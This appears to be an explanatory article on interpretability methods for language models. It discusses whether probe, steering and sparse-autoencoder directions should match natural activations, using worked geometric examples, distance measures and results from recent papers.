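# Should interpretability directions be required to lie on the activation distribution?

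## What are probe, steering and dictionary directions?

Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of this work on language models describes the network's internal states using directions in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Researchers try to match each direction to something a person could name, such as French text, a refusal or the Golden Gate Bridge. They use a probe direction to detect a property in an internal state, and they add a steering vector to the state to change what the network does. A dictionary atom is one of many directions whose weighted sum approximates the state. All three kinds of direction can fail to match anything that occurs when the network processes ordinary text, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

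### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test case, the list has 768 entries, so an activation is a point in a 768-dimensional space.

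Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately, using a wide row of neurons that each apply a simple nonlinear function. Neither part overwrites the activation. Each computes an update and adds it on:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

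hₗ is the activation after layer l, and h′ₗ is the activation after the attention update. hₗ is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of every attention and MLP block up to that point. Researchers call this sum the residual stream, a view of activations that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The equation leaves out a normalisation step that rescales activations between blocks, but it explains why so many methods work by adding vectors, since an added vector enters the later layers in the same way as a block's output.

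### Why researchers look for directions

Single neurons mostly don't match clean features of the input, although Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that it "would be very convenient" if they did. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several things a person would consider unrelated. In the residual stream, there is the further problem that individual coordinates have no special status. The MLP's neuron axes are meaningful because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Nothing comparable happens in the residual stream, so one could rotate its coordinates, adjust the weights to match, and leave the computation essentially unchanged.

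The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in activation space rather than to a single neuron. The length of the activation along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction shifts the network's behaviour towards the concept. The strong version says that this is true of all concepts and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of their directions, while the weak version says it is true of only some concepts. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find good support for the weak version, since simple linear methods can detect and change a great many properties. They also collect counterexamples to the strong version, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that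 holds in some settings.

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition is the idea that networks represent features as these nearly perpendicular directions, and so represent more features than they have dimensions. As a result, features interfere with each other. If two unit-length directions have a dot product of 0.1, a feature with strength 5 along one will register as 0.5 along the other, even if the other feature is absent. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

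Elhage and colleagues showed the tradeoff in small networks trained on synthetic data. When the features were usually all present, a network with five features and two dimensions kept the two most important features and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, the network represented more than two and used its nonlinearity to filter out the interference. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with more than enough dimensions for their features.

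### Reading, pushing and decomposing

A probe reads a property from an activation with the score

w·h + b

where w is the probe direction, b is a constant, and the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The usual way to get w is logistic regression. A researcher gathers activations from labelled examples, say true and false sentences, and converts each score s into a probability with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). An optimiser then adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as they can. A score above zero counts as a detection. The probe changes nothing in the network, so high accuracy shows that a linear rule can extract the information. It leaves open whether any later layer uses it.

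Steering does change the network's state. It replaces an activation h with

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. The standard recipe for v is the difference in means. One runs the network on prompts that have some property and on prompts that lack it, averages the activations from each set at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other. Whatever the two sets share roughly cancels.

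A steering vector depends a good deal on which activations it is built from. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) steered three language models to do things like fill their answers with emoji, mention cats or refuse a request. They added the vector the same way each time and varied only the activations they built it from. Vectors built from the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour, before any answer exists, had an average success rate of 0.476, compared with 0.198 for vectors built from the average over an answer that already displays the behaviour. Each figure uses the best layers and strength for each setting, and an answer had to be readable as well as on target to count as a success. So a vector built entirely from activations the network really produced can still be poor at producing the behaviour.

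The names "probe direction" and "steering vector" describe how a vector is used, and one vector can be used both ways. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested directions for 500 concepts per task in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, using w·h to detect each concept and h + αw to make the model write about it. It ran both tests on logistic-regression probes and differences in means. The difference in means was among the best detectors, but asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model better than any method that edits activations, so a direction that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily control it well.

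Dictionary methods start without a concept in mind. They approximate every activation as a weighted sum,

h ≈ Σ zᵢdᵢ

usually plus a constant offset. The dᵢ are the dictionary atoms. There are many more of them than dimensions, which is where superposition comes in, and for any one activation nearly all the weights zᵢ are zero. The common tool for finding atoms is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two halves. Its encoder computes the weights:

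z = ReLU(E(h − b) + c)

E is a matrix, b and c are constant vectors, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = Dz + b, and the columns of the matrix D are the atoms. In the basic design, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set it out, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

over a large collection of activations. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error and the other is a charge for using atoms, with λ as the price. The designers fix every atom at length one, because training could otherwise dodge the charge by shrinking the weights and lengthening the atoms.

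The sparsity penalty also has an unwanted effect called shrinkage. For example, with a single atom, an activation equal to that atom, and λ = 1, the correct weight z is 1, but the loss (1 − z)² + z is lowest at z = ½, so the SAE reconstructs the activation at half its length. The gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues reduces shrinkage by computing which atoms to use separately from their weights.

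Once an SAE has its atoms, people or other language models propose a label for each one by reading the texts on which its weight is largest. Each SAE feature has two directions. A row of the encoder detects the feature, much as a probe does, and the atom writes it back into the activation. The *AXBENCH* experiments steer with an SAE by adding the atom.

### Testing a direction by swapping activations

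Activation patching replaces all or part of one run's activation with the value from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give an example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart, and checks whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The same test is repeated for other layers and components. The prompts determine what the test can find. Swapping in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate where the model handles the language instead of the landmark. Inserting activations from a run that shows a behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether those activations are enough to restore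 the behaviour. The reverse swap tests whether they are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer such swaps to setting activations to zero, partly because swaps tend to leave the network closer to its usual states.

Swapping whole neurons works badly when a property lies along a slanted direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS), from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, rotates the activation into new coordinates, swaps some of those, and rotates back. For a single direction v of length one this amounts to

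h + (v·h_source − v·h)v

so the activation keeps everything except its component along v, which now comes from the source run. The researcher first writes down a simple program that the network might be implementing. An optimiser then searches for the rotation under which the swaps change the output as that program predicts, with the network's own weights frozen. The share of swaps that give the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy.

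A toy example from Geiger and colleagues shows why the rotation matters. Their network computes the logical AND of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Does h₁ store the first input and h₂ the second? To test this, run the network on (0, 1) and overwrite h₁ with its value from (1, 1). If the guess were right, the network would now behave as if both inputs were 1. In fact h₁ becomes 0.60, h₂ stays at 0.94, the sum is 1.54 and the output is "false". Now undo the 20-degree rotation that the weights apply, so that the new coordinates equal the two inputs, and make the same swap. The output is "true".

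The network's four possible inputs produce four distinct activations. The rotated swap gives one of these, the activation for the input (1, 1), while swapping the neuron gives (0.60, 0.94), which no input produces.

### What the dispute is about

Reference inputs are the inputs a researcher has chosen to study. Natural activations are the activations a model produces on those inputs when nobody alters them, and their distribution is the activation distribution. It probably covers very little of the activation space. *MANCE* (2026), which presents a method for erasing concepts from activations, assumes that natural activations occupy a structured region with fewer dimensions than the full space. An intervention, meaning any deliberate change to an activation during a run, can easily move the activation out of that region.

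One position is that a direction explains a network only if it concerns states the network enters. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, argue that causal tests rest on the assumption that the states they create are realistic, and that researchers often don't check this. Some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. Such a large change could activate parts of the network that stay idle on ordinary text, and a researcher could then mistake their effect for the normal mechanism. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call one version of this mistake an interpretability illusion.

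The opposing position is based on the fact that each layer of a network has a definite output for every possible input vector, determined by the same weights whether or not any text produces that vector. In the AND network, Geiger and colleagues also force h₁ to 1.34 on the input (0, 1), higher than any of the four inputs makes it. The sum is then 2.28 and the output flips to "true", as the rule implies. The four natural activations alone could not have established that rule, because countless other rules separate one point from three. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) makes the general point that an experiment cannot distinguish two proposed mechanisms that agree at every state it reaches, so keeping to familiar states limits what it can establish.

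In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and write that the phenomena are "simply facts about how networks work". But they don't treat every point in the space as equally interesting, and they say that anyone who wants to understand how a network computes should care about variation among the states its inputs can produce. So the disagreement is partly about which facts count as an explanation.

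The question is also partly about what "on the distribution" means, since the phrase could describe the direction itself or the state that results from using it. Different claims also seem to need different evidence. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) distinguishes what a direction can make a network do from what the network itself does. A successful intervention along the direction shows the first, and the paper's experiments measure the second by swapping in a whole activation from another run. A direction that makes a model refuse dangerous requests may be enough for an engineer who wants that behavior, but saying that the model normally uses that direction to decide to refuse is a much stronger claim. Grant and colleagues call the harm from unrealistic states "inherently claim dependent", and the requirement that directions respect the activation distribution may likewise depend on the claim.

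## What does it mean for a direction to lie on the activation distribution?

The activation distribution is a distribution over complete internal states, and none of the three kinds of direction is a complete state. A probe direction is a set of weights for reading states, a steering vector is a change to a state, and a dictionary atom is a part of one. We therefore need to define what it means for a direction to lie "on the distribution". At least five definitions are in use, and the same vector can satisfy some but not others.

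### Seven days on a circle

The days of the week are a convenient example because their activations form a shape we can draw. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, 2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for each answer. The seven averages lie around a loop in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday.

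Suppose the loop is a circle of radius 1 with the days evenly spaced, 360°/7 ≈ 51.4° apart. If Monday is at (1, 0), Thursday is three steps round, at (−0.90, 0.43). The midpoint of the straight line between them is at about (0.05, 0.22), which is 0.22 from the centre. The nearest days to it are Tuesday and Wednesday, both 0.81 away, almost as far as neighbouring days are from each other (0.87). If every activation is one of the seven points, the network never produces this midpoint.

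Subtracting Monday from Thursday gives the vector (−1.90, 0.43), which difference-in-means would produce for steering from Monday to Thursday.

### Five requirements

The most literal requirement is that the vector itself resemble an activation. The Monday-to-Thursday vector doesn't, because its length is 1.95, almost twice that of any day. Even when shrunk to length 1, it matches no day, because it ends 13° beyond Thursday.

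A requirement that a vector lie in the span of natural activations, meaning the set of all their weighted sums, including those with negative weights, is much easier to meet. It is usually too easy, since any 768 linearly independent activations from GPT-2 small span its whole activation space. A common remedy is to use principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most, and keep only enough of them to cover, say, 95% of the variance. The weekdays vary equally in both dimensions, so their high-variance subspace is the entire plane, which includes the midpoint but also points a thousand units away.

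The convex hull, the set of all weighted averages, excludes such distant points. The hull of the seven days is a seven-sided polygon with its interior. It still includes the midpoint between Monday and Thursday, and the empty centre. Grant and colleagues use the hull of a single class's activations, and a hull around the Thursday activations alone would exclude the midpoint. A cone is looser than a hull because its weights can add up to anything, as long as none are negative. Because the days surround the origin, their cone is again the whole plane.

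One can also require a direction to be a difference between natural activations, as the Monday-to-Thursday vector is. The tangent is the limiting case, the direction in which the activation would move if the input changed very slightly. At Monday, the tangent to the circle is (0, 1). *How to track your tangent space* (2026) gives a reason to prefer tangents to directions that leave the surface. It takes an argument about classifiers, that someone can manipulate gradient-based explanations by altering the space perpendicular to the data, and applies it to activations. That is grounds to suspect explanations that depend on those perpendicular directions.

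However, a tangent requires a curve, and researchers have only individual activations. Wurgaft and colleagues reduce these to 64 principal components and fit a smooth curve through the average for each day, so the arcs between days are interpolated. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) looked for inputs to the same model whose activations fall on those arcs. Naming a time of day moved the activation at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as naming a time did. Prompts that were ambiguous between two days mostly moved it inwards along one day's radius. On this evidence, the weekdays are seven separate states, and the tangent at Monday points into the gap between them. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) reports a similar problem for months, where a curve through the labelled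 averages passes through regions with few activations.

The last requirement is that the state after an intervention, h + αv, should be likely. Whether it is depends on the starting activation h and the strength α as well as on the vector v. Adding the Monday-to-Thursday vector to Monday at full strength gives Thursday. At half strength, it gives the midpoint between the two days, which is inside the circle. Adding the full vector to Tuesday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is 1.76 from the centre and far outside the circle.

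*MANCE* defines its constraint in this last way, by where the edited point lands, and approximates it with tangent directions. The approximation is good for short steps. A step of 0.1 along the tangent at Monday ends 1.005 from the centre, but a step of 1 ends at 1.41. Grant and colleagues add a condition about meaning. They count an intervention meant to produce Thursday as divergent unless it lands among natural Thursday states, even if it lands exactly on a natural Monday state.

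### What one can ask of a probe, a steering vector and an atom

Real activations also share a large component across inputs. We can add this to the example by lifting the whole circle to height 5 along a third axis, so that Monday becomes (1, 0, 5).

A probe with weights (1, 0, 0) and no constant gives Monday a score of 1. A probe with weights (1, 0, 3) and a constant of −15 gives Monday and every other day the same scores as the first probe. Natural activations can't be used to choose between the two, because they never vary along the third axis. It is reasonable to require a probe direction to lie in the subspace where activations vary, which here selects the first probe and removes the unnecessary weight on the third axis. It makes little sense to require the weights to look like an activation. The requirement about end states applies only when somebody adds the probe direction to an activation.

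A steering vector should be judged by whether it matches a natural difference between activations and by where it moves the activation it is added to. The Monday-to-Thursday vector is now (−1.90, 0.43, 0). Every activation has a third coordinate of 5, so the vector is outside both the hull and the cone. Requiring steering vectors to lie in either would rule this one out, even though adding it to Monday's activation gives exactly Thursday's.

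Atoms are harder to judge, because each represents part of a state, and that part may never occur alone. With an offset of (0, 0, 5), four atoms pointing both ways along the first two axes can rebuild all seven days using nonnegative weights. Three of the four match no day when added individually to the offset. Seven atoms that are copies of the days would also work. Requiring atoms to resemble activations or lie in their hull, as these seven do, is a choice about what a dictionary is for. With either dictionary, the rebuilt activation should be a likely state.

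### A tool for states applied to a difference

Researchers have tried to interpret steering vectors by running them through SAEs trained on activations. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed why the results were misleading. They used 340 pairs of prompts to build a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in a two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The SAE gave its largest weight, 95.04, to feature 4888. When they ran a vector of zeros through the SAE, the same feature got a weight of 89.06, and four of the top five features were the same as before. So the apparent interpretation came almost entirely from the constants inside the SAE.

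The lifted circle shows how this happens. Imagine an SAE feature that computes 5 minus the third coordinate. It is zero on every natural activation, because they all have a third coordinate of 5. The Monday-to-Thursday vector has a third coordinate of 0, so the feature takes the value 5, even though the feature has nothing to do with either day. Making the vector longer doesn't help, because its third coordinate stays 0. Mayne and colleagues found the same with the real vector. It was much shorter than a typical activation, but rescaling it to a normal length didn't restore the shared part that the subtraction had removed.

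They also found that 51.2% of the features active on the prompts were stronger on the prompts without corrigibility, so the steering vector should have negative amounts of them. An SAE can only output nonnegative weights, so it gives these features a weight of zero and can even assign weight to the wrong feature. For example, features 14004 and 3517 point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.82, so a decrease in 14004 registered as an increase in 3517, which was rarely active on either set of prompts.

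Mayne and colleagues suggested, but had not yet tested, running the SAE on the two original activations and then subtracting the weights. Every input to the SAE is then a natural activation and negative weights are possible, though the errors of the two reconstructions can add up. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead trains a small SAE on steering vectors themselves and leaves out the decoder's constant, so the SAE is designed to handle differences.

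### How to measure distance

A new activation almost never exactly matches an earlier one, so any test of whether an activation is natural needs a measure of distance and a cutoff.

The simplest measure is the distance to the nearest natural activation. This distance depends on the number of activations collected, and it counts movement in every direction equally. Moving Monday's activation by 0.3 along an axis where activations never vary gives a distance of 0.3, less than half the midpoint's 0.81, even though no change of weekday could produce that move.

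Mahalanobis distance corrects for unequal variation:

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. A step of 5 is half a standard deviation along an axis with variance 100, and five standard deviations along an axis with variance 1. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses this distance and sets the cutoff at the 95th percentile, which means that about one natural activation in 20 fails the test. The trouble is that the measure assumes a single cloud that is densest in the middle. On the original flat circle, each coordinate has variance ½, so every real day has a distance of 1.41. The midpoint has a distance of 0.31 and the empty centre has 0, which makes them look more typical than any day.

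Small variances are also hard to estimate reliably, so researchers often reduce the activations to their main principal components first. This leaves out any movement outside those components unless it is measured separately. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) keeps 200 components and adds a term for the remainder.

Local principal components can follow a curved surface. The method fits a flat patch to the natural activations around a point, often 30 of them, and measures how far the tested state is from that patch. The patch has enough dimensions to keep 95% of the activations' variance. *Curveball Steering* (2026) applies a measure of this kind to artificial curved surfaces and finds that the deviation grows with steering strength. With sparse data, the patch can have too many dimensions. The best line through Sunday, Monday and Tuesday keeps only 93% of their variance,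 so the patch needs a second dimension, which makes it the entire plane and gives the midpoint a distance of zero. On a densely sampled circle, the patches are instead tangent lines that extend forever, and every point outside the circle lies on one of them. Taking the smallest distance over all patches, as the formula in Grant and colleagues' appendix does, therefore gives all those points a distance of zero. Using only the patch at the nearest activation avoids this.

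One can also estimate density directly by placing a bell curve on each natural activation and adding up the curves. The estimate depends on how wide the curves are. With a width of 0.3, the density at each weekday is about 16 times that at the midpoint, but with a width of 1, the density is higher at the midpoint than at any weekday.

Other measures compare whole collections of states. Earth Mover's Distance is the average distance the points of one collection have to move to turn it into the other. If an intervention turned every Monday state into a Thursday state and vice versa, the collection would stay the same and the distance would be zero, even though each state would be in the wrong sentence. A few extreme states can also have little effect on the average.

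Fréchet distance compares only averages and covariances:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A round blob at the centre of the weekday circle, with variance ½ in each direction, has a Fréchet distance of zero from the seven days. The raw number also needs a baseline. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, compared two samples of natural activations with each other and got 0.22 for a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 2.60 for an eight-billion-parameter one. SAE reconstructions scored 1.99 and 6.91, so a score of 2 would be poor for the small model and better than the natural baseline for the large one.

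Luo and colleagues' main contribution is a model of the activation distribution. It is a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic samples, trained on a billion activations. It assumes no particular shape for the distribution, so in principle it can learn that a ring of activations has an empty center. They suggest that a high loss under such a model might flag unusual activations, but leave this for future work. Their model treats each token's activation separately, so a measure based on it would not flag a normal Thursday activation in a sentence about Monday.

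A few huge coordinates can overwhelm many of these measures. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single principal component accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. In GPT-2 the share is 97%, so a subspace that keeps 95% of the variance is a single line. Their SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that component. Those reconstructions would look almost perfect by ordinary Euclidean distance. Mahalanobis distance largely avoids this problem by rescaling each direction.

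A distance measure that better captures the geometry of the activations isn't necessarily a good test of an explanation. Liu and Chen find that several of these measures are poor at identifying misleading interventions.

### Natural for which inputs?

The same state can be common for one set of reference inputs and absent for another. Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday and found that the activations for each day were widely scattered, typically 0.65 of the ring's radius from that day's average. On the ideal circle, the midpoint is 0.81 of the radius from the nearest day, only 1.2 times that scatter, so ordinary text could well put the network near it. The researchers then replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. This removed the shift caused by the preceding words and reduced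 the scatter to 0.23. The midpoint's distance from the nearest day is 3.5 times that. The midpoint may therefore be an ordinary state for weekdays in general but a very strange one for any given sentence. The second comparison seems more relevant to most interventions, which change an activation without changing the preceding text.

Task prompts define a narrower distribution. Liu and Chen add artificial units to language models and ensure that they stay inactive on every prompt in their benchmark, which consists of template sentences about verb agreement and pronouns. A state that activates the units is unnatural for those sentences. But the construction doesn't keep the units inactive on other text, such as a recipe or a legal contract, so the same state could be natural for pretraining text. The distribution also depends on which token positions are included. When Delisle and Tan excluded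 the first position of each text, the share of the dominant component in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 97% to 3%.

Real users may send long conversations, pasted code and deliberate attacks that are rare in a sample of web pages. Someone checking whether a model is safe to release would want to count the states these inputs produce as natural. A measure fitted to other data may transfer imperfectly. Luo and colleagues trained their diffusion model on activations from a base language model. Replacing activations with the diffusion model's reconstructions raised prediction loss by 0.051 in that base model and by 0.086 in its instruction-tuned version.

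The broadest definition of the activation distribution includes activations from every possible input. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, point out that a model with a limited context length accepts a finite number of prompts, so its natural activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Under assumptions that fit common transformers, they prove that adding a difference-in-means vector to an activation almost surely produces one that no prompt can produce. Someone could choose a vector that makes the activation at one token exactly match another prompt's, but the activations at the next token would almost surely differ.

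Their theorem also covers random vectors of any size, so the lack of an exact match doesn't distinguish a small change from a large one. Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three models and found large gaps. This is more informative, although no search can cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. A list of every possible input can show which states are reachable, but not which are likely. That also requires deciding how much weight to give a string of random characters compared with an English sentence.

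## Does a probe direction describe states the network visits?

A probe can be accurate even if activations hardly vary in the direction of its weights. Neuroscientists encountered this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and took a large weight on a sensor as evidence that the sensor had picked up the process of interest. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed that this inference can fail. A probe direction is what the paper calls a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the measurements. The paper distinguishes filters from patterns, which describe how the measurements change when the signal increases.

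### An accurate probe where activations hardly vary

Their simplest example has two measurements, which we can treat as the two coordinates of an activation:

x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n

Suppose a network's activations have two coordinates, x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is the signal, such as whether a sentence is true, and n is something unrelated, such as the sentence's length. Let s and n be independent, with variances of 1 and 4. The probe w = (1, −1) computes x₁ − x₂ = s, so it reads the signal perfectly. But changing s moves only x₁, so the signal moves activations along (1, 0), which is 45° away from w. The second coordinate contains no information about s, but the probe subtracts it to cancel n.

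The covariance matrix of the activations is

Σ = [[5, 4], [4, 4]]

The activations have a variance of 8.53 along their highest-variance axis and 0.47 along their lowest-variance axis, and w is within 4° of the lowest-variance axis. Keeping only the first principal component would retain 95% of the variance, but the best remaining readout would have a correlation of only 0.26 with s. So requiring probes to lie in high-variance directions can rule out the best probe. Excluding only the axes along which activations never vary is safer.

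Haufe and colleagues also give a formula that converts a filter into its pattern:

a = Σw / var(w·x)

Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score. In the example, Σw = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0). Dividing by the score's variance, which is 1, gives the pattern a = (1, 0), as expected. The pattern is also the smallest change, in Mahalanobis distance, that raises the score by 1. Adding either (2, 0), at a distance of 2, or (1, −1), at a distance of 2.06, raises the score by 2. The distances are close, but (1, −1) also lowers n by 1, so it changes the sentence's apparent length as well as its truth.

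Haufe and colleagues tested the formula on simulated recordings from 64 sensors, where they knew the true pattern. The weights of an unregularised classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. Two kinds of regularisation raised this to 0.65 and 0.76, and converting the weights into patterns raised it to at least 0.96 in every case. The covariance between each sensor and the class label did equally well. With two classes, that covariance is proportional to the difference in class means.

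### Why the weights are poorly determined

The probes (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 3) gave matching scores for every day on the lifted weekday circle, although their directions are 72° apart. A penalty on large weights would select the first only because it is shorter. Language model activations have thousands of dimensions, and probe datasets often have fewer examples than that, which leaves axes along which the training examples don't vary.

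Axes with a little variance cause a different problem. If both classes have bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance, the best linear probe is

w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference in means and Σ_W is the covariance within each class. Along each principal axis of Σ_W, this divides the difference between the classes by the variance. If the true variance along an axis is 0.02 and the sample gives 0.01, the weight doubles. Regularisation limits such errors by adding a constant λ to every variance:

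w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

A regularized linear probe can use the direction w_λ = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the class means, Σ_W is the within-class covariance, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the regularization. Suppose that true and false sentences are equally common, Δμ = (2, 0) and all four entries of Σ_W are 4. Then w_λ is proportional to (4 + λ, −4). As λ approaches 0, the direction approaches (1, −1). At λ = 4 it is (2, −1), and for very large λ it approaches (1, 0), the direction of the difference in means. The choice of λ can therefore turn the probe by up to 45°.

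These directions also differ in accuracy. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. If n is normally distributed, the three directions have AUROCs of 1, 0.92 and 0.76.

Computing the difference in means doesn't require dividing by a variance, so it avoids the magnified errors. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) applies the conversion formula to the ideal probe, Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, and shows that its pattern is the difference in means. The difference in means is therefore a more natural candidate for steering, even though it is the weakest detector of the three.

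But the pattern also includes everything that varies with the signal. Suppose longer sentences are more often true, so that s and n have a covariance of 1. The pattern is now (2, 1), and adding it raises n as well as s. The probe (1, −1) still reads s exactly.

### Converting a reading direction into a writing direction

At the last layer of a language model, the relation between the two kinds of direction can be worked out from the model's weights. The model gives each token y a vector g(y) and predicts it with probability proportional to exp(h·g(y)), where h is the last-layer activation. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are then h·(g("queen") − g("king")), so the difference between the two token vectors works as a probe. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) assumes that other male–female pairs differ in the same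 direction, and takes this as the reading direction for gender. Unlike a trained probe, this direction wouldn't pick up a correlation in the training data, such as French text being mostly about men.

The writing direction is the change in h between contexts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Adding it should make female words more likely relative to their male counterparts without changing the odds of French over English. Suppose the reading directions are (1, 0) for female and (1, 1) for French. Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises both scores by 1, but adding (1, −1) raises the female score by 1 and leaves the French score unchanged.

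The causal inner product is a way of finding such writing directions. It replaces the ordinary dot product of two reading directions u and v with uᵀMv, and chooses M so that the result is zero for any two concepts that can vary independently. Mu is then the writing direction for u. Park and colleagues estimate M as the inverse covariance of the token vectors over the whole vocabulary, on the assumption that knowing whether a random word is French says little about its gender. If words in the example vary independently in the two concepts, with variance 1 in each, then

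Cov(g) = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and M = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]

and M turns (1, 0) into (1, −1).

The ordinary dot product is an arbitrary choice here, because doubling the first coordinate of every activation and halving it in every token vector would change the angle between the reading and writing directions without changing any prediction. The estimate of M uses no activations, so one still has to check whether the resulting direction matches a difference the network produces.

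A follow-up, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, calls adding a probe's weights to an activation a "type mismatch". Its alternative, dual steering, takes many small steps Δ that each solve

Cov(g | h)Δ = εw

where ε is a small number and the covariance weights tokens by their current probabilities, so the conversion changes with the prompt. In Gemma-3-4B, adding a probe for third-person verbs moved probability from "maintain" to unrelated tokens such as "to", while dual steering moved it to "maintains". Simply adding the difference in means also avoided much of this leakage for several concepts. The proof that dual steering disturbs other concepts least assumes that the probe is right everywhere, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees this away from the training distribution. Both methods are derived for the last layer, while most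 steering happens earlier.

### Do probes still work on new inputs?

A probe that relies on cancellation works only if the relationship between coordinates stays the same. On new inputs where x₂ = −n, the probe (1, −1) computes s + 2n, which is noisier than x₁ alone. Weights on axes that didn't vary in training are even riskier. If new text raised the weekday circle from 5 to 5.5, Thursday's score on the probe (1, 0, 3) would rise from −0.90 to 0.60, a false positive.

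*Latent Undertow* (2026) measured the loss by training probes on 28 of 29 datasets and testing them on the one left out. The best probe for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged an AUROC of 0.918 on datasets left out of training, compared with 0.998 on datasets included in it. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), the performance of probes for language learners' writing proficiency fell by 37.9% on new collections of texts, apparently because the probes had relied on the language and topic of each text.

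How well a probe works on other datasets depends heavily on its training inputs. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes in three models to predict how much longer an answer would be, then tested them on other datasets against a baseline that always guessed the dataset's median. Probes trained on natural text beat the baseline in 29 of 44 tests, but those trained on synthetic text beat it in only 2 of 28.

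Some probes transfer well even between models. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), safety probes trained on a base model had similar accuracy on its instruction-tuned and distilled successors, in four model families. The angle between two models' safety directions poorly predicted whether a probe would transfer. This could happen if very different weights can produce nearly the same scores. The probes still needed new thresholds for each dataset, and on one test set they did little better than a classifier that used only the text.

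Differences in means seem to generalise better than trained weights. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman (2026) found that they transferred best between models across the main tasks. The paper cites an earlier finding that, within one model, they generalise to new inputs better than logistic regression. This fits the example, where x₁ alone is a mediocre readout but doesn't depend on x₂ behaving as before.

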